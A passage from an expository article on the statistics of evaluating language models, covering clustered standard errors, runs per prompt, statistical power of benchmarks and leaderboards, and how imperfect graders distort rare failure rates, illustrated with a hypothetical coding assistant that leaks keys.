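Suppose the engineers find nine leaks in 3,000 runs, a rate of 0.30%. The ordinary standard error is 0.10 percentage points however the leaks are spread across prompts. The clustered standard error is also 0.10 if nine prompts leak once each, but it is 0.17 if three prompts leak three times each and 0.30 if one prompt leaks nine times. In the last case, the normal 95% interval runs from −0.3% to 0.9%. Only one of the 300 prompts failed, and counting prompts instead of runs gives an upper bound of 4.74/300, or 1.6%. With no failures, both standard errors are zero.

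Clustered standard errors also become too small when there are few clusters, even if failures are common. The formula compares each cluster with an average calculated from those same clusters. With a single cluster, the differences from that average add up to zero, so the standard error is zero. With two equal clusters, the estimated variance is on average half the true variance. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered benchmarks with at most 100 questions and found that neither ordinary nor clustered normal intervals achieved their nominal coverage.

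Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found the same weakness in the cluster bootstrap, a related method that repeatedly draws whole clusters at random from the results and recalculates the score. Qiu tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding tasks from 12 software repositories, using 40 tasks per test. When the tasks came from eight repositories, the 95% intervals contained a system's score on all 500 tasks 91% of the time. This fell to 82% with four repositories, 53% with two, and zero with one.

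When there are few clusters, Anglin recommends multiplying the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the larger critical value from Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. This halves the effective sample size with five clusters and reduces it by 12% with 20. The tester then uses the corrected sample size to calculate an interval that remains reliable near 0% and 100%, such as the Wilson interval.

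In Anglin's simulations, 20 people each wrote about 30 texts, and a classifier labeled about 90% of them correctly. One such interval, based on the effective sample size alone, contained the true accuracy 93.0% of the time, and the correction raised this to 94.7%. A 10% error rate is far from rare, though, and the method needs an estimate of ρ, so it doesn't solve the case of a test with no failures.

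### Measured correlations

Trials that share a template can be very similar. Qiu also studied GSM-Symbolic, which has many variants of a grade-school math problem for each template. A small math model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Ordinary 95% intervals were about 13.5 points wide in both cases, but they contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with ten.

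Qiu estimated from pilot data that ρ for these templates was about 0.74. The design effect predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.8, but Qiu measured about 3.5. The test with one problem per template used a large share of the available templates, so its scores varied less than the formula predicts. After Qiu adjusted for this, the predicted factor was 3.49 and the measured factor was 3.52. Planners need this adjustment for a benchmark with only a few dozen sources.

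Outcomes on tasks from the same repository are much less correlated. In the SWE-bench results, the median ρ was 0.034, and it fell to 0.012 after Qiu adjusted for task difficulty. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. Even a small ρ can greatly reduce the effective sample size when clusters are large. With 100 tasks per repository, for example, a ρ of 0.03 gives a design effect of about 4.

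Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The squares of these ratios are the design effects, which imply within-cluster correlations (ρ) of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Miller concluded that the published intervals for the Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow.

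Responses to the same prompt can also form a cluster. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four chatbots to recommend estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers in European cities, and recorded whether each answer named a particular person. Running 120 prompts five times on each chatbot gave 2,400 responses. The correlation within prompts was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.90, so the responses carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. Żatuchin wrote the paper for a company that works on how AI systems mention brands, but this correction makes the paper's results look weaker.

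Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at several temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is). A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Across the four models, 72% to 82% of the requests got the same label all 20 times.

| What the trials share | Benchmark or source | Approximate ρ |
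|---|---|---|
| A math template | GSM-Symbolic, Qiu | 0.74 |
| A reading passage | DROP, calculated from Miller | 0.5 |
| A math problem in ten languages | MGSM, calculated from Miller | 0.3 |
| A request for a recommendation | Żatuchin | 0.26 |
| A reading passage | RACE-H, calculated from Miller | 0.1 |
| A software repository | SWE-bench Verified, Qiu | 0.03 |

None of these values comes from failures as rare as 1 in 1,000. They also vary within a benchmark. Across the systems in Qiu's SWE-bench data, ρ mostly lay between 0.007 and 0.073. In Żatuchin's study, the design effect was 2.3 for Polish prompts and 8.9 for Baltic ones. The engineers should therefore treat a ρ taken from another study as a planning assumption and estimate it again from their own failures.

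Testers also have to choose the right clusters. Anthropic advises grouping by the unit of randomization, which is whatever the tester drew at random. If engineers picked 30 repositories at random and wrote ten prompts for each, the clusters are the repositories. Correlation within groups need not matter if every test includes the groups in the same proportions. Qiu grouped the MATH-500 benchmark by subject and difficulty and got a ρ of 0.40, but this caused no problem when every test had the same mix of subjects and difficulties.

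### Why more runs find more failing prompts

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) says that testing each prompt only a few times substantially underestimates risk. Whether it does depends on how the tester measures risk. On average, the share of runs that fail is the same with one run per prompt as with a hundred, but the number of prompts that fail at least once rises with more runs. For example, a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of failing at least once in five runs and a 78% chance in 150 runs.

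Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured both quantities on 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. They ran each prompt on two small open models, first five times and then 150 times in a separate test.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
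| Prompts with an unsafe response, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe response, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

The share of unsafe responses barely changed in the longer test, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen had no failures in five runs, 790 produced at least one in the 150-run test. Some of these may be grading errors, since the automatic judge agreed with a human reviewer on only 80% of a sample of responses and could mislabel a safe answer in any of the 150 runs.

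The failures were still highly clustered. If every prompt had shared Gemma's average failure rate of 0.63%, about 3,500 prompts would have failed at least once in 150 runs, but only 290 did. Fitting a beta-binomial model to the results from five runs gives a ρ of about 0.5 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen. For Gemma, the fitted model predicts about 210 failing prompts in 150 runs. This is lower than the actual 290 because more prompts had very low failure rates than the fitted beta distribution predicts. The beta-binomial bound is likely to have similar errors.

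Engineers who want to find and fix the prompts that can fail have good reason to run each prompt many times. To label each prompt correctly, Larsen recommends ten runs when results from several temperatures are combined. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the first five runs to predict which of the remaining prompts would fail. The 10% it ranked highest contained 25% of the prompts that later failed for Qwen and 19% for Gemma. Prompts selected this way are no longer a random sample, so engineers can't simply add their failures to an estimate of the overall rate.

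### The best number of runs per prompt

To estimate a failure rate, the engineers have to divide their budget between writing new prompts and rerunning old ones. Let c_p be the cost of preparing a prompt and c_s the cost of running and grading it once. With a budget B, they can afford k = B/(c_p + m·c_s) prompts. The variance of the estimated rate is:

Var(p̂) = (σ²/k) · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Substituting for k gives a variance proportional to:

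(c_p + m·c_s) · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] = c_p·ρ + c_s·(1 − ρ) + m·c_s·ρ + c_p·(1 − ρ)/m

Only the last two terms depend on m. One grows with m and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

m = √[(c_p/c_s) · (1 − ρ)/ρ]

| ρ | Prompt costs the same as a run | Prompt costs 10 runs | Prompt costs 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6 | 18 | 57 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 9 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
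| 0.74 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

If a prompt costs $5 to write and check, a run costs 5 cents and ρ = 0.5, ten runs per prompt give the lowest variance for a given budget. Five or twenty runs would raise the variance by only 4%, while a single run would raise it by 67%. If the engineers can take prompts from user logs at almost no cost, they should run each one once.

Miller reaches the same limit with a different calculation. If prompts' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, two answers per prompt reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. In that case ρ = 1/3, so a prompt is worth at most three independent trials.

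Lowering the temperature does not remove this limit. At a temperature of zero, repeated runs are almost identical, so ρ is close to 1 and reruns add little, although 5% to 12% of prompts in Larsen's tests still changed label. Lowering the temperature can also change the rate, so a result at zero may not match the rate at the temperature people use. In an example of Miller's, a model answers true-or-false questions with success rates spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. At a temperature of zero it always gives its more likely answer, so its average score rises from 67% to 75%.

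### Conditions that vary between or within prompts

Clustering can either help or hurt a comparison, depending on how the engineers assign the conditions. Suppose long conversations triple every prompt's leak rate. Since ρ is roughly the chance that a failed prompt fails again, ρ triples too, say from 0.1 to 0.3.

If half the prompts run only in short conversations and the other half only in long ones, with ten runs per prompt, the design effects are 1.9 and 3.7. Multiplying the two terms in the variance of the log rate ratio by these factors raises the requirement from 8,700 trials per arm to about 20,400, or 2,040 prompts per arm.

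If every prompt runs ten times in each kind of conversation, the condition varies within prompts. A prompt that leaks easily then raises the count in both arms by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the ratio. Only the variation between runs of the same prompt remains, which is a share 1 − ρ of the total:

Var(ln R̂) ≈ (1 − ρ₁)/(n·p₁) + (1 − ρ₀)/(n·p₀)

This takes about 7,400 trials per arm, from 740 prompts. That is fewer trials than the independent design needs and about a third as many as the between-prompt design needs.

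Żatuchin's study contains both kinds of comparison. Each prompt belonged to one type of business, so Żatuchin used the design effect to compare estate agents with insurance brokers. All four models answered every prompt, so Żatuchin tested the differences between models by shuffling the outcomes within each prompt. Grok named a person in 38.0% of responses and Gemini in 9.3%. The shared prompts made the comparison between models more precise, but applying a design effect would have made the test less sensitive.

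McNemar's test for paired runs isn't valid when each prompt contributes ten pairs, because those pairs are not independent. Miller instead calculates the difference for each pair and applies the clustered formula to the differences.

### Effects that differ from prompt to prompt

The saving from running both conditions on every prompt depends on the condition having a similar effect on each one. Let τ² be the variance of the effect across prompts, and ω² the variance that chance adds when the effect on one prompt comes from a single run in each condition. With k prompts and m runs per condition, the variance of the average effect is:

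Var(average effect) = (τ² + ω²/m)/k

Running each prompt more times reduces only the second term. Reducing the first term, τ²/k, requires more prompts.

Suppose that length has no effect on the leak rate for 90% of prompts but multiplies it by 21 for the other 10%. The average rate still triples, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 21 = 3. A study with 30 prompts has an 18% chance of including at most one length-sensitive prompt, in which case the ratio for those prompts is at most 1.7. Rerunning the same prompts would only measure that ratio more precisely. Even with unlimited runs, the ratio would have a standard deviation of 1.1 across studies with 30 prompts and 0.35 across studies with 300.

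The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument about language experiments in 1973. Researchers would show the same few words to many volunteers, find a difference between two kinds of words, and claim that it held for the whole language. More volunteers could make the result more precise for those words, but generalizing to other words required sampling more words.

Żatuchin faced the same limit when testing whether chatbots name people more often in English than in the local language. Nine prompts had exact translations, and each version got 20 responses. The chatbots named someone in 36.7% of the English responses and 15.6% of the local-language ones. A standard test that treats all 360 responses as independent gives a p-value of 0.000007, while a test based on the nine pairs of prompts gives 0.095.

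The effect may also differ between cities. Across all Amsterdam prompts, the chatbots named someone in 19.0% of English responses and 1.7% of Dutch ones. For Warsaw, they did so in 29.0% of English responses and 36.7% of Polish ones, a difference in the opposite direction that may be due to chance. Because the effect seems to vary, a new study would be more informative if it translated additional prompts instead of running the same nine again.

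## Evidence that published comparisons are too small

Researchers usually compare language models on accuracy. Errors on these tests are far more common than leaked keys, but many of the tests have still been too small. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated how often published comparisons had enough test items to detect the claimed improvements.

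### A survey from 2020

Card and colleagues first examined GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that researchers then used to rank models. They took 14 papers about models that scored at least as well on it as BERT, an influential model of the time. The papers contained 119 accuracy comparisons and 57 claims of improvement, and most did not report a significance test.

When two models answer the same questions, power depends on the size of the gain and on how often the models disagree. Card and colleagues estimated both by regression. They used published results to predict the gain from the baseline's accuracy and the task. To predict disagreement, they obtained the test answers of ten strong models from GLUE's organizers. The regression for disagreement explained 97% of the variation, and the one for gains explained 69%. They then calculated the smallest gain over the best existing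 model that they could detect with 80% power on each GLUE task and on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test.

| Task | Test items | Smallest detectable gain (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI, matched | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 9,847 | 0.68 | 1.29 |
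| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 8,862 | 0.56 | 2.23 |

On the three smallest tasks, the average claimed gain was well below what the test could reliably detect. A gain of 0.63 points on MRPC, for example, is 11 more correct answers out of 1,725, but reliable detection required a gain of about 28. If two models disagreed as often as the estimate for MRPC implies, the test would detect a true gain of 0.63 points only about a fifth of the time.

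On the other six tasks, the average gain was large enough to detect. But those gains were measured against older, weaker models, and Card and colleagues expected future gains to be smaller. They suggested enlarging MRPC and SST-2 or retiring them.

To judge past claims, they used all the other comparisons to predict the gain and the disagreement for each reported improvement. Only 46% of these improvements had a predicted power of at least 80%, and about 51% would have been statistically significant.

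They also checked whether such predictions work. For 143 submissions to the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard, they used validation set results to predict which would have 80% power to show an improvement over the previous best model. Of the 19 they picked, 14 were significantly better on the test set, compared with three of the other 124.

Card and colleagues simulated machine translation comparisons using data from four pairs of English-to-German systems. They compared systems by BLEU, the standard score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. A typical test set of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point, just short of the usual target.

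Studies with human raters did worse. In 41 papers from a major 2019 conference, Card and colleagues found 117 comparisons in which people rated a new system and its best competitor on a numerical scale. Of these comparisons, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and only 18% used more than 200. About a third did not report how many ratings each item received.

The most common design had three people rate each of 100 items. In simulations that were based on larger datasets and included differences between raters and between items, this design was usually too small to detect a difference below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was too small to detect a difference of 0.05 even when ratings varied less than usual.

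### Leaderboards and human preferences in 2026

Kotawala found similar problems on more recent leaderboards. One analysis compared five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, giving 40 pairwise comparisons. Eleven were unresolved, meaning the test had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. These were all seven comparisons with gaps of 2 percentage points or less and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 comparisons with larger gaps were resolved.

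Kotawala also compared adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Four of the nine pairs were unresolved, and this rose to six after a correction for questions that share a subject.

A gap is "unresolved" if it is less than 2.80 standard errors from zero, which is equivalent to a p-value above about 0.005. A gap can therefore be unresolved but still significant at the usual 5% level. For example, the eighth and ninth models on MMLU-Pro were 0.86 points apart, which gives a p-value of about 0.007 with Kotawala's sample sizes. Most readers would call that a clear difference, but it counts as unresolved. Four of the nine pairs are unresolved, while three fail the 5% standard.

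The count of six depends on which subjects the claim covers. The fourth model beat the fifth by 6.6 points, a gap that about 430 independent questions would have been enough to detect. Because the gap was concentrated in certain subjects, the correction raised the requirement to 13,621 questions. The correction is appropriate if the claim extends to subjects outside the test, but unnecessary if it concerns only the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, since the test already includes them all. Other ways of grouping the questions gave counts from five to nine. The count of nine came from grouping by difficulty, and those groups are not a random sample from any larger set.

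Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studied Chatbot Arena, a site where people see answers from two models and choose the better one. If the better model wins a share ½ + δ of the choices, detecting the difference with 90% power takes:

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

Lee analyzed 34 pairs of models with at least 200 choices each, leaving out ties. In six pairs, or 17.6%, the better model won no more than 60% of the time. The median margin in those six was 7.2 points, and detecting a margin that size requires about 506 choices. With 200 choices, a test would detect it about half the time.

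Data from the well-sampled Arena pairs do not support the claim in Lee's abstract that most comparisons need far more judgments than researchers typically collect. The median pair had a margin of 32 points and needed only 26 choices. Lee points out that pairs with clear differences may attract more votes, so pairs with fewer votes could be harder to separate. Close contests were also more common in a dataset of code comparisons, where they made up 41% of the total.

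Lee recommends estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 choices, but a pilot that small can leave the required sample size very uncertain. In one of Lee's examples, a model wins 56% of 50 choices, and the formula gives a required sample size of 731. The 95% interval for that win rate runs from 42% to 70%. If the true rate were 70%, about 66 choices would be enough, and if it were 50%, there would be no difference to find.

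### Safety benchmarks

Kaur calculated the power of eight public safety suites to detect that a new model has half the failure rate of an old one. If the old model's failure rate is 1%, power ranges from 14.9% to 59.3% across the suites. It is 22.6% for AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400. Reaching 80% power takes 3,679 prompts per model in a one-sided test and 4,670 in a two-sided test.

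More of the suites are large enough when failures are common. If the old rate is 8%, the same formula requires about 433 prompts per model, and half of the suites have at least that many.

Kaur calculated these figures from assumed failure rates and took only the number of prompts from each suite. The two suites at the ends of the range are also unlike the others. The 250 prompts in XSTest are harmless and measure unnecessary refusals, and SafetyBench, with 2,100 questions in the version Kaur used, is a multiple-choice test.

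The power figures are probably too high for the smaller suites. At failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, AdvBench would produce about five failures from the old model and two or three from the new one. At the same one-sided 5% level, the exact test for comparing two counts would detect the difference only about 13% of the time. Prompts built from shared templates would lower the power further.

Kaur also treated the two models as if they answered different prompts. Pairing their answers could greatly increase the power of a large suite. If the new model failed only on prompts where the old one had also failed, SafetyBench's power would rise above 95%. AdvBench would still be too small, because only one model would fail on an average of 2.6 prompts, and a one-sided exact test needs at least five such prompts to reach significance.

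### Why rare failures need larger tests

Detecting a given ratio takes about the same number of failures at any baseline rate, so a benchmark that is large by ordinary standards can be too small when failures are rare. MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, was almost large enough to detect a 0.86-point difference in accuracy. The same number of coding tasks in each arm would produce about 12 leaks at the baseline rate of 0.1%, which is enough to reliably detect only increases of about 2.6-fold or more.

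A small difference in percentage points is easier to detect when failures are rare, because the counts vary less. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% takes roughly 8,000 trials per arm, while detecting the same 0.2-point difference between two accuracies near 50% would take nearly a million. Few people care about 0.2 points of accuracy, but a tripling of leaked keys could change how a company uses the assistant.

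### Exaggerated and reversed effects

A study that is too small can mislead even when it finds a significant effect. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe two errors that significant results can contain. A type M error is an error of magnitude. They measure it with the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. A type S error is an estimate with the wrong sign, such as a decrease when the true effect is an increase.

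Exaggerated estimates and wrong signs both become more common as power falls, because only an unusually large estimate can then reach significance. If estimates follow a normal distribution, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and wrong signs below about 10%.

Their main example is a 2007 study of 2,972 people, which reported that 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Other research on sex ratios at birth had usually found differences of around 1 percentage point or less. If the true difference was 1 point, a statistically significant estimate from a study of this size would be about eight times too large on average, and it would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

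Language benchmarks can have the same problem. Card and colleagues give the example of two models that agree on 90% of 500 questions and have a true difference of 2 percentage points. The power is about 25%, and significant results overstate the difference by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 questions, the power is nearly 80% and the factor is 1.1.

Suppose the engineers test for a rare leak by running 3,000 short and 3,000 long conversations, and length actually triples the leak rate. On average, they would find 3 leaks in the short conversations and 9 in the long ones. With a two-sided exact test, their power is 31%. If they find 3 leaks in the short conversations, they need at least 12 in the long ones for a significant result, so the observed ratio must be at least 4. If they find only 1 in the short conversations, they need at least 8 in the long ones.

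Among the significant results, the median observed ratio is 7.5, even though the true ratio is 3. More than 99% of these results overstate the effect. About one in seven has no leaks in short conversations, so the observed ratio is infinite. An engineer who planned a follow-up study around a ratio of 7.5 would make it far too small to detect the true ratio of 3.

A wrong sign is very unlikely here, because when length triples the leak rate, short conversations rarely produce more leaks than long ones. The risk is larger for small effects. If length raises the rate by only 20%, 10,000 tasks of each kind would produce about 10 leaks in short conversations and 12 in long ones. The exact test would find a significant difference in fewer than 5% of studies. In about one in nine of those studies, long conversations would appear safer. In most of the rest, the observed rate would be at least twice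 as high in long conversations as in short ones.

Low power also increases the share of significant findings that are false. Suppose the engineers use 3,000 tasks per arm to test each of 20 features of a conversation, and two of the features triple the leak rate while the other 18 have no effect. On average, they will find 0.6 real effects and 0.2 false ones, so about a quarter of their discoveries will be false, even though the exact test has a false-alarm rate of only 1.2% at these counts.

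If researchers publish mainly their significant results, the published effects will be too large on average. Card and colleagues looked for signs of this in the human-rating studies. Larger studies reported slightly smaller differences, as we would expect if publication were selective, but the correlation was weak and could easily have been due to chance.

### The dispute over retrospective power

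Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, criticize the common practice of calculating a finished study's power by assuming that the true effect equals the observed one. The result, called observed power, adds no information because it depends only on the p-value and the significance level. A p-value of exactly 0.05, for example, corresponds to an observed power of about 50%.

Suppose the engineers run 3,000 tasks of each kind and find 3 leaks in short conversations and 9 in long ones. The log-ratio test gives a p-value of 0.10, and the observed power is 38%. Observed power in this test depends only on the p-value, so a study of three million tasks with a p-value of 0.10 would also have an observed power of 38%. The engineers therefore can't conclude from the 38% that their study was too small.

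Among nonsignificant results, those with the highest observed power have the lowest p-values, so they are the strongest evidence against "no effect". Some researchers interpret these results the opposite way, as good evidence of no effect.

The objection also applies to a minimum detectable effect used to interpret a result. With 3,000 tasks per arm and a baseline of 0.1%, the minimum detectable ratio is about 5.8. If the baseline arm has 3 leaks and the other has 9, the difference is not significant, but the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.8 to 11. The data are compatible with a tenfold increase, so an engineer can't conclude from the nonsignificant result that the true ratio is below 5.8.

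Hoenig and Heisey recommend the confidence interval instead. To claim that a condition makes no important difference, a researcher can use an equivalence test, which requires the 90% interval to lie entirely within limits chosen in advance. If length has no effect, the engineers would need about 36,000 tasks per arm for an 80% chance of showing that the ratio is between ½ and 2.

Other writers defend some forms of retrospective power. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) accepts that the observed power of a single test is often uninformative but objects that people cite Hoenig and Heisey for broader claims than they made. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) adds that researchers are wrong to assume that calculating power before a study is always desirable and calculating it afterwards is always suspect. An effect size taken from a small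 pilot can be as wrong as one taken from the finished study.

Gelman and Carlin recommend power calculations both before and after a study, provided the assumed effect size comes from outside the study's data. The 31% figure in the engineers' study is legitimate because the engineers suspected a tripling before they ran any tasks. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, adds that he would not usually use these tools himself, because he prefers not to summarize results by their statistical significance.

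Card and colleagues mostly avoid the circularity because they predicted each gain from the other comparisons rather than from its own result. Their predictions still rely on published gains, which may be exaggerated. If so, the true gains were smaller than the predictions, and fewer than 46% of the claims had adequate power.

The objection applies more strongly to Kotawala's leaderboard counts because they use the observed gaps. Kotawala acknowledges that the verdict on each pair contains no more information than its p-value, but replies that the calculation estimates how many questions a benchmark would need to detect a gap of the observed size, not whether a ranking is true. That is a reasonable use, but the estimate is poor when the observed gap is close to zero. When Kotawala resampled the seven closest pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the sample-size estimates for three were too uncertain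 to show whether the benchmark was large enough.

*NLPStatTest* (Zhu, Mak and colleagues, 2020) presents a toolkit that can estimate power by resampling a study's own scores. These estimates can help to plan a larger test, but at the original sample size they have the same flaw as observed power. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a large enough test will make even a trivial difference significant.

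### Paired answers and fixed test sets

Some warnings about small tests use a formula that assumes the models answer different questions, although most benchmarks give every model the same ones. On the 40 leaderboard comparisons, Kotawala found that a paired calculation, which accounts for the shared questions, required fewer questions by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.3 to 5.4). This weakens any claim based on the unpaired formula, but it doesn't change the results of Card and colleagues or Kotawala, who had already used paired calculations. Pairing may not reduce the number of questions as much for rare failures, because it helps only when the same tasks tend to fail in both arms.

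Kotawala also notes that a significance test is unnecessary if people care only about the questions in the benchmark. A model that answers 11 more MRPC questions correctly is better on those 1,725 questions, whatever the p-value. Card and colleagues agree but say that researchers usually want to know how a model will do on new data of the same kind.

A fixed set of prompts makes sense for some safety tests. The engineers might keep a list of 50 prompts that once made the assistant leak a key, and run the list before every release. They would not need to treat those prompts as a sample from a larger population, but they would still have to run each one several times.

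## Grading errors when failures are rare

The calculations so far assume that the grader labels every trial correctly. A real grader makes two kinds of mistakes. Its sensitivity, Se, is the probability that it flags a trial that failed. Its false-positive rate, f, is the probability that it flags a trial that did not fail. (Medical papers usually report specificity, which is 1 − f.)

Suppose a model grades the coding assistant's tasks with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. In 100,000 short-conversation tasks, the assistant leaks about 100 keys, and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags about 500 of the 99,900 clean tasks. So about 85% of its flags are false, and it flags 0.59% of tasks, almost six times the true leak rate.

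Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect grader overstates low failure rates and understates high ones. False positives and missed failures cancel at a true failure rate of f/(f + 1 − Se), which is 4.8% for the grader above.

### How false flags shrink a ratio

If long conversations triple the leak rate, 100,000 long-conversation tasks produce about 270 true flags and 500 false ones. The total is 769, compared with 590 for short conversations, so a true ratio of 3 gives an observed ratio of 1.3. For rare failures, the observed ratio is about 1 + v(R − 1), where R is the true ratio and v is the share of baseline flags that are real, which is 0.15 here.

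The ratio formula, with flags in place of failures, then requires about 33,000 trials per arm instead of 8,700.

| False-positive rate | Share of baseline flags that are false | Observed ratio, if the true ratio is 3 | Trials per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0 | 9,600 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 2.8 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 53% | 1.9 | 14,000 |
| 0.5% | 85% | 1.3 | 33,000 |
| 1% | 92% | 1.2 | 58,000 |

The first row shows that missed failures alone barely affect a comparison. They remove the same share of leaks from both arms, so the ratio stays at 3 and the study needs only 11% more trials. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports a similar pattern in simulations. When the test for infection had no false positives and missed the same share of cases in both groups, the estimated odds ratio was off by 1% to 3%. When the test's specificity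 was 99%, the estimate moved toward "no effect" by 8% to 38% across scenarios.

Grading errors distort the ratio between two failure rates more when failures are rarer. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gives an example in which event rates of 10% and 5%, a ratio of 2, appear as a ratio of 1.46 when sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 95%. At event rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same errors would reduce the ratio to 1.01. When about a third of patients have the outcome, even a poor grader may be tolerable. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* describes a trial of 2,512 patients in which the smallest detectable difference was 5.4 percentage points with perfect grading and under 10 points with a text classifier whose sensitivity and specificity were both 80%.

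These examples mostly assume that the grader errs equally often in both arms, but a model grader has more chances to make mistakes in a long transcript. If its false-positive rate were 0.5% in short conversations and 0.7% in long ones, the observed ratio would be 1.34 even if length had no effect on leaks. That is higher than the ratio a true tripling produces when the grader's error rates are the same in both arms. If the grader instead had no false positives but its sensitivity fell from 90% in short conversations to 30% in long ones, a true tripling would produce an observed ratio of 1.

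### Missed failures and the zero-failure bound

Missed failures matter more when a test ends with no flags. A task produces a correct flag with probability Se × p, so this product replaces p in the rule of three:

upper bound ≈ 3/(n × Se)

To show that the leak rate is below 0.1%, the engineers need 3,328 tasks without a flag if the grader catches 90% of leaks, and 5,990 if it catches half. They would also have to review any flags, because a grader with a 0.5% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 17 of 3,328 tasks.

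Sensitivity can be much lower than testers expect. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. By the rule of three, the gate's sensitivity to such defects was at most 13%. If that sensitivity was zero, no number of passed conversations would put a limit on the failure rate.

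The grading missed defects partly because the gate did not use the judge model's scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge model wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues also found that the grading missed more defects when spotting them required comparing several turns of a conversation, which is a reason to measure sensitivity separately for long conversations.

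Measuring sensitivity requires known failures, and a random sample of 1,000 tasks contains only about one leak. The engineers could instead plant keys in log files and count how many the grader flags. If it flags 27 of 30, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the uncertainty is large. In a similar example from Anglin, with 30 known positives and an estimate of 88%, the Wilson interval is 72% to 96%.

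The upper bound on the leak rate should account for this uncertainty. One method is to split the 5% error allowance equally between the two estimates. With 27 of 30 planted leaks caught, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit on sensitivity is 73% at 97.5% confidence. The upper bound after n tasks with no flags is then 5.0/n instead of 3/n. This bound also assumes that planted leaks are as hard to spot as real ones.

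### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a way to correct the results of an imperfect screening test. The observed flag rate, q, combines true and false flags:

q = Se·p + f·(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the corrected estimate:

p̂ = (q̂ − f)/(Se − f)

For the coding assistant, the correction gives (0.5895% − 0.5%)/(0.9 − 0.005) = 0.1%, the true leak rate. The correction is right on average, but the number of flags varies randomly between tests, and the estimate is negative if the observed flag rate falls below f. In a test of 10,000 short conversations, the engineers expect 50 false flags and 9 true ones. They have an 11% chance of seeing fewer than 50 flags in total and getting a negative estimate. With 1,000 tasks, the chance is 30%. These are the chances even if the engineers know the grader's error rates exactly.

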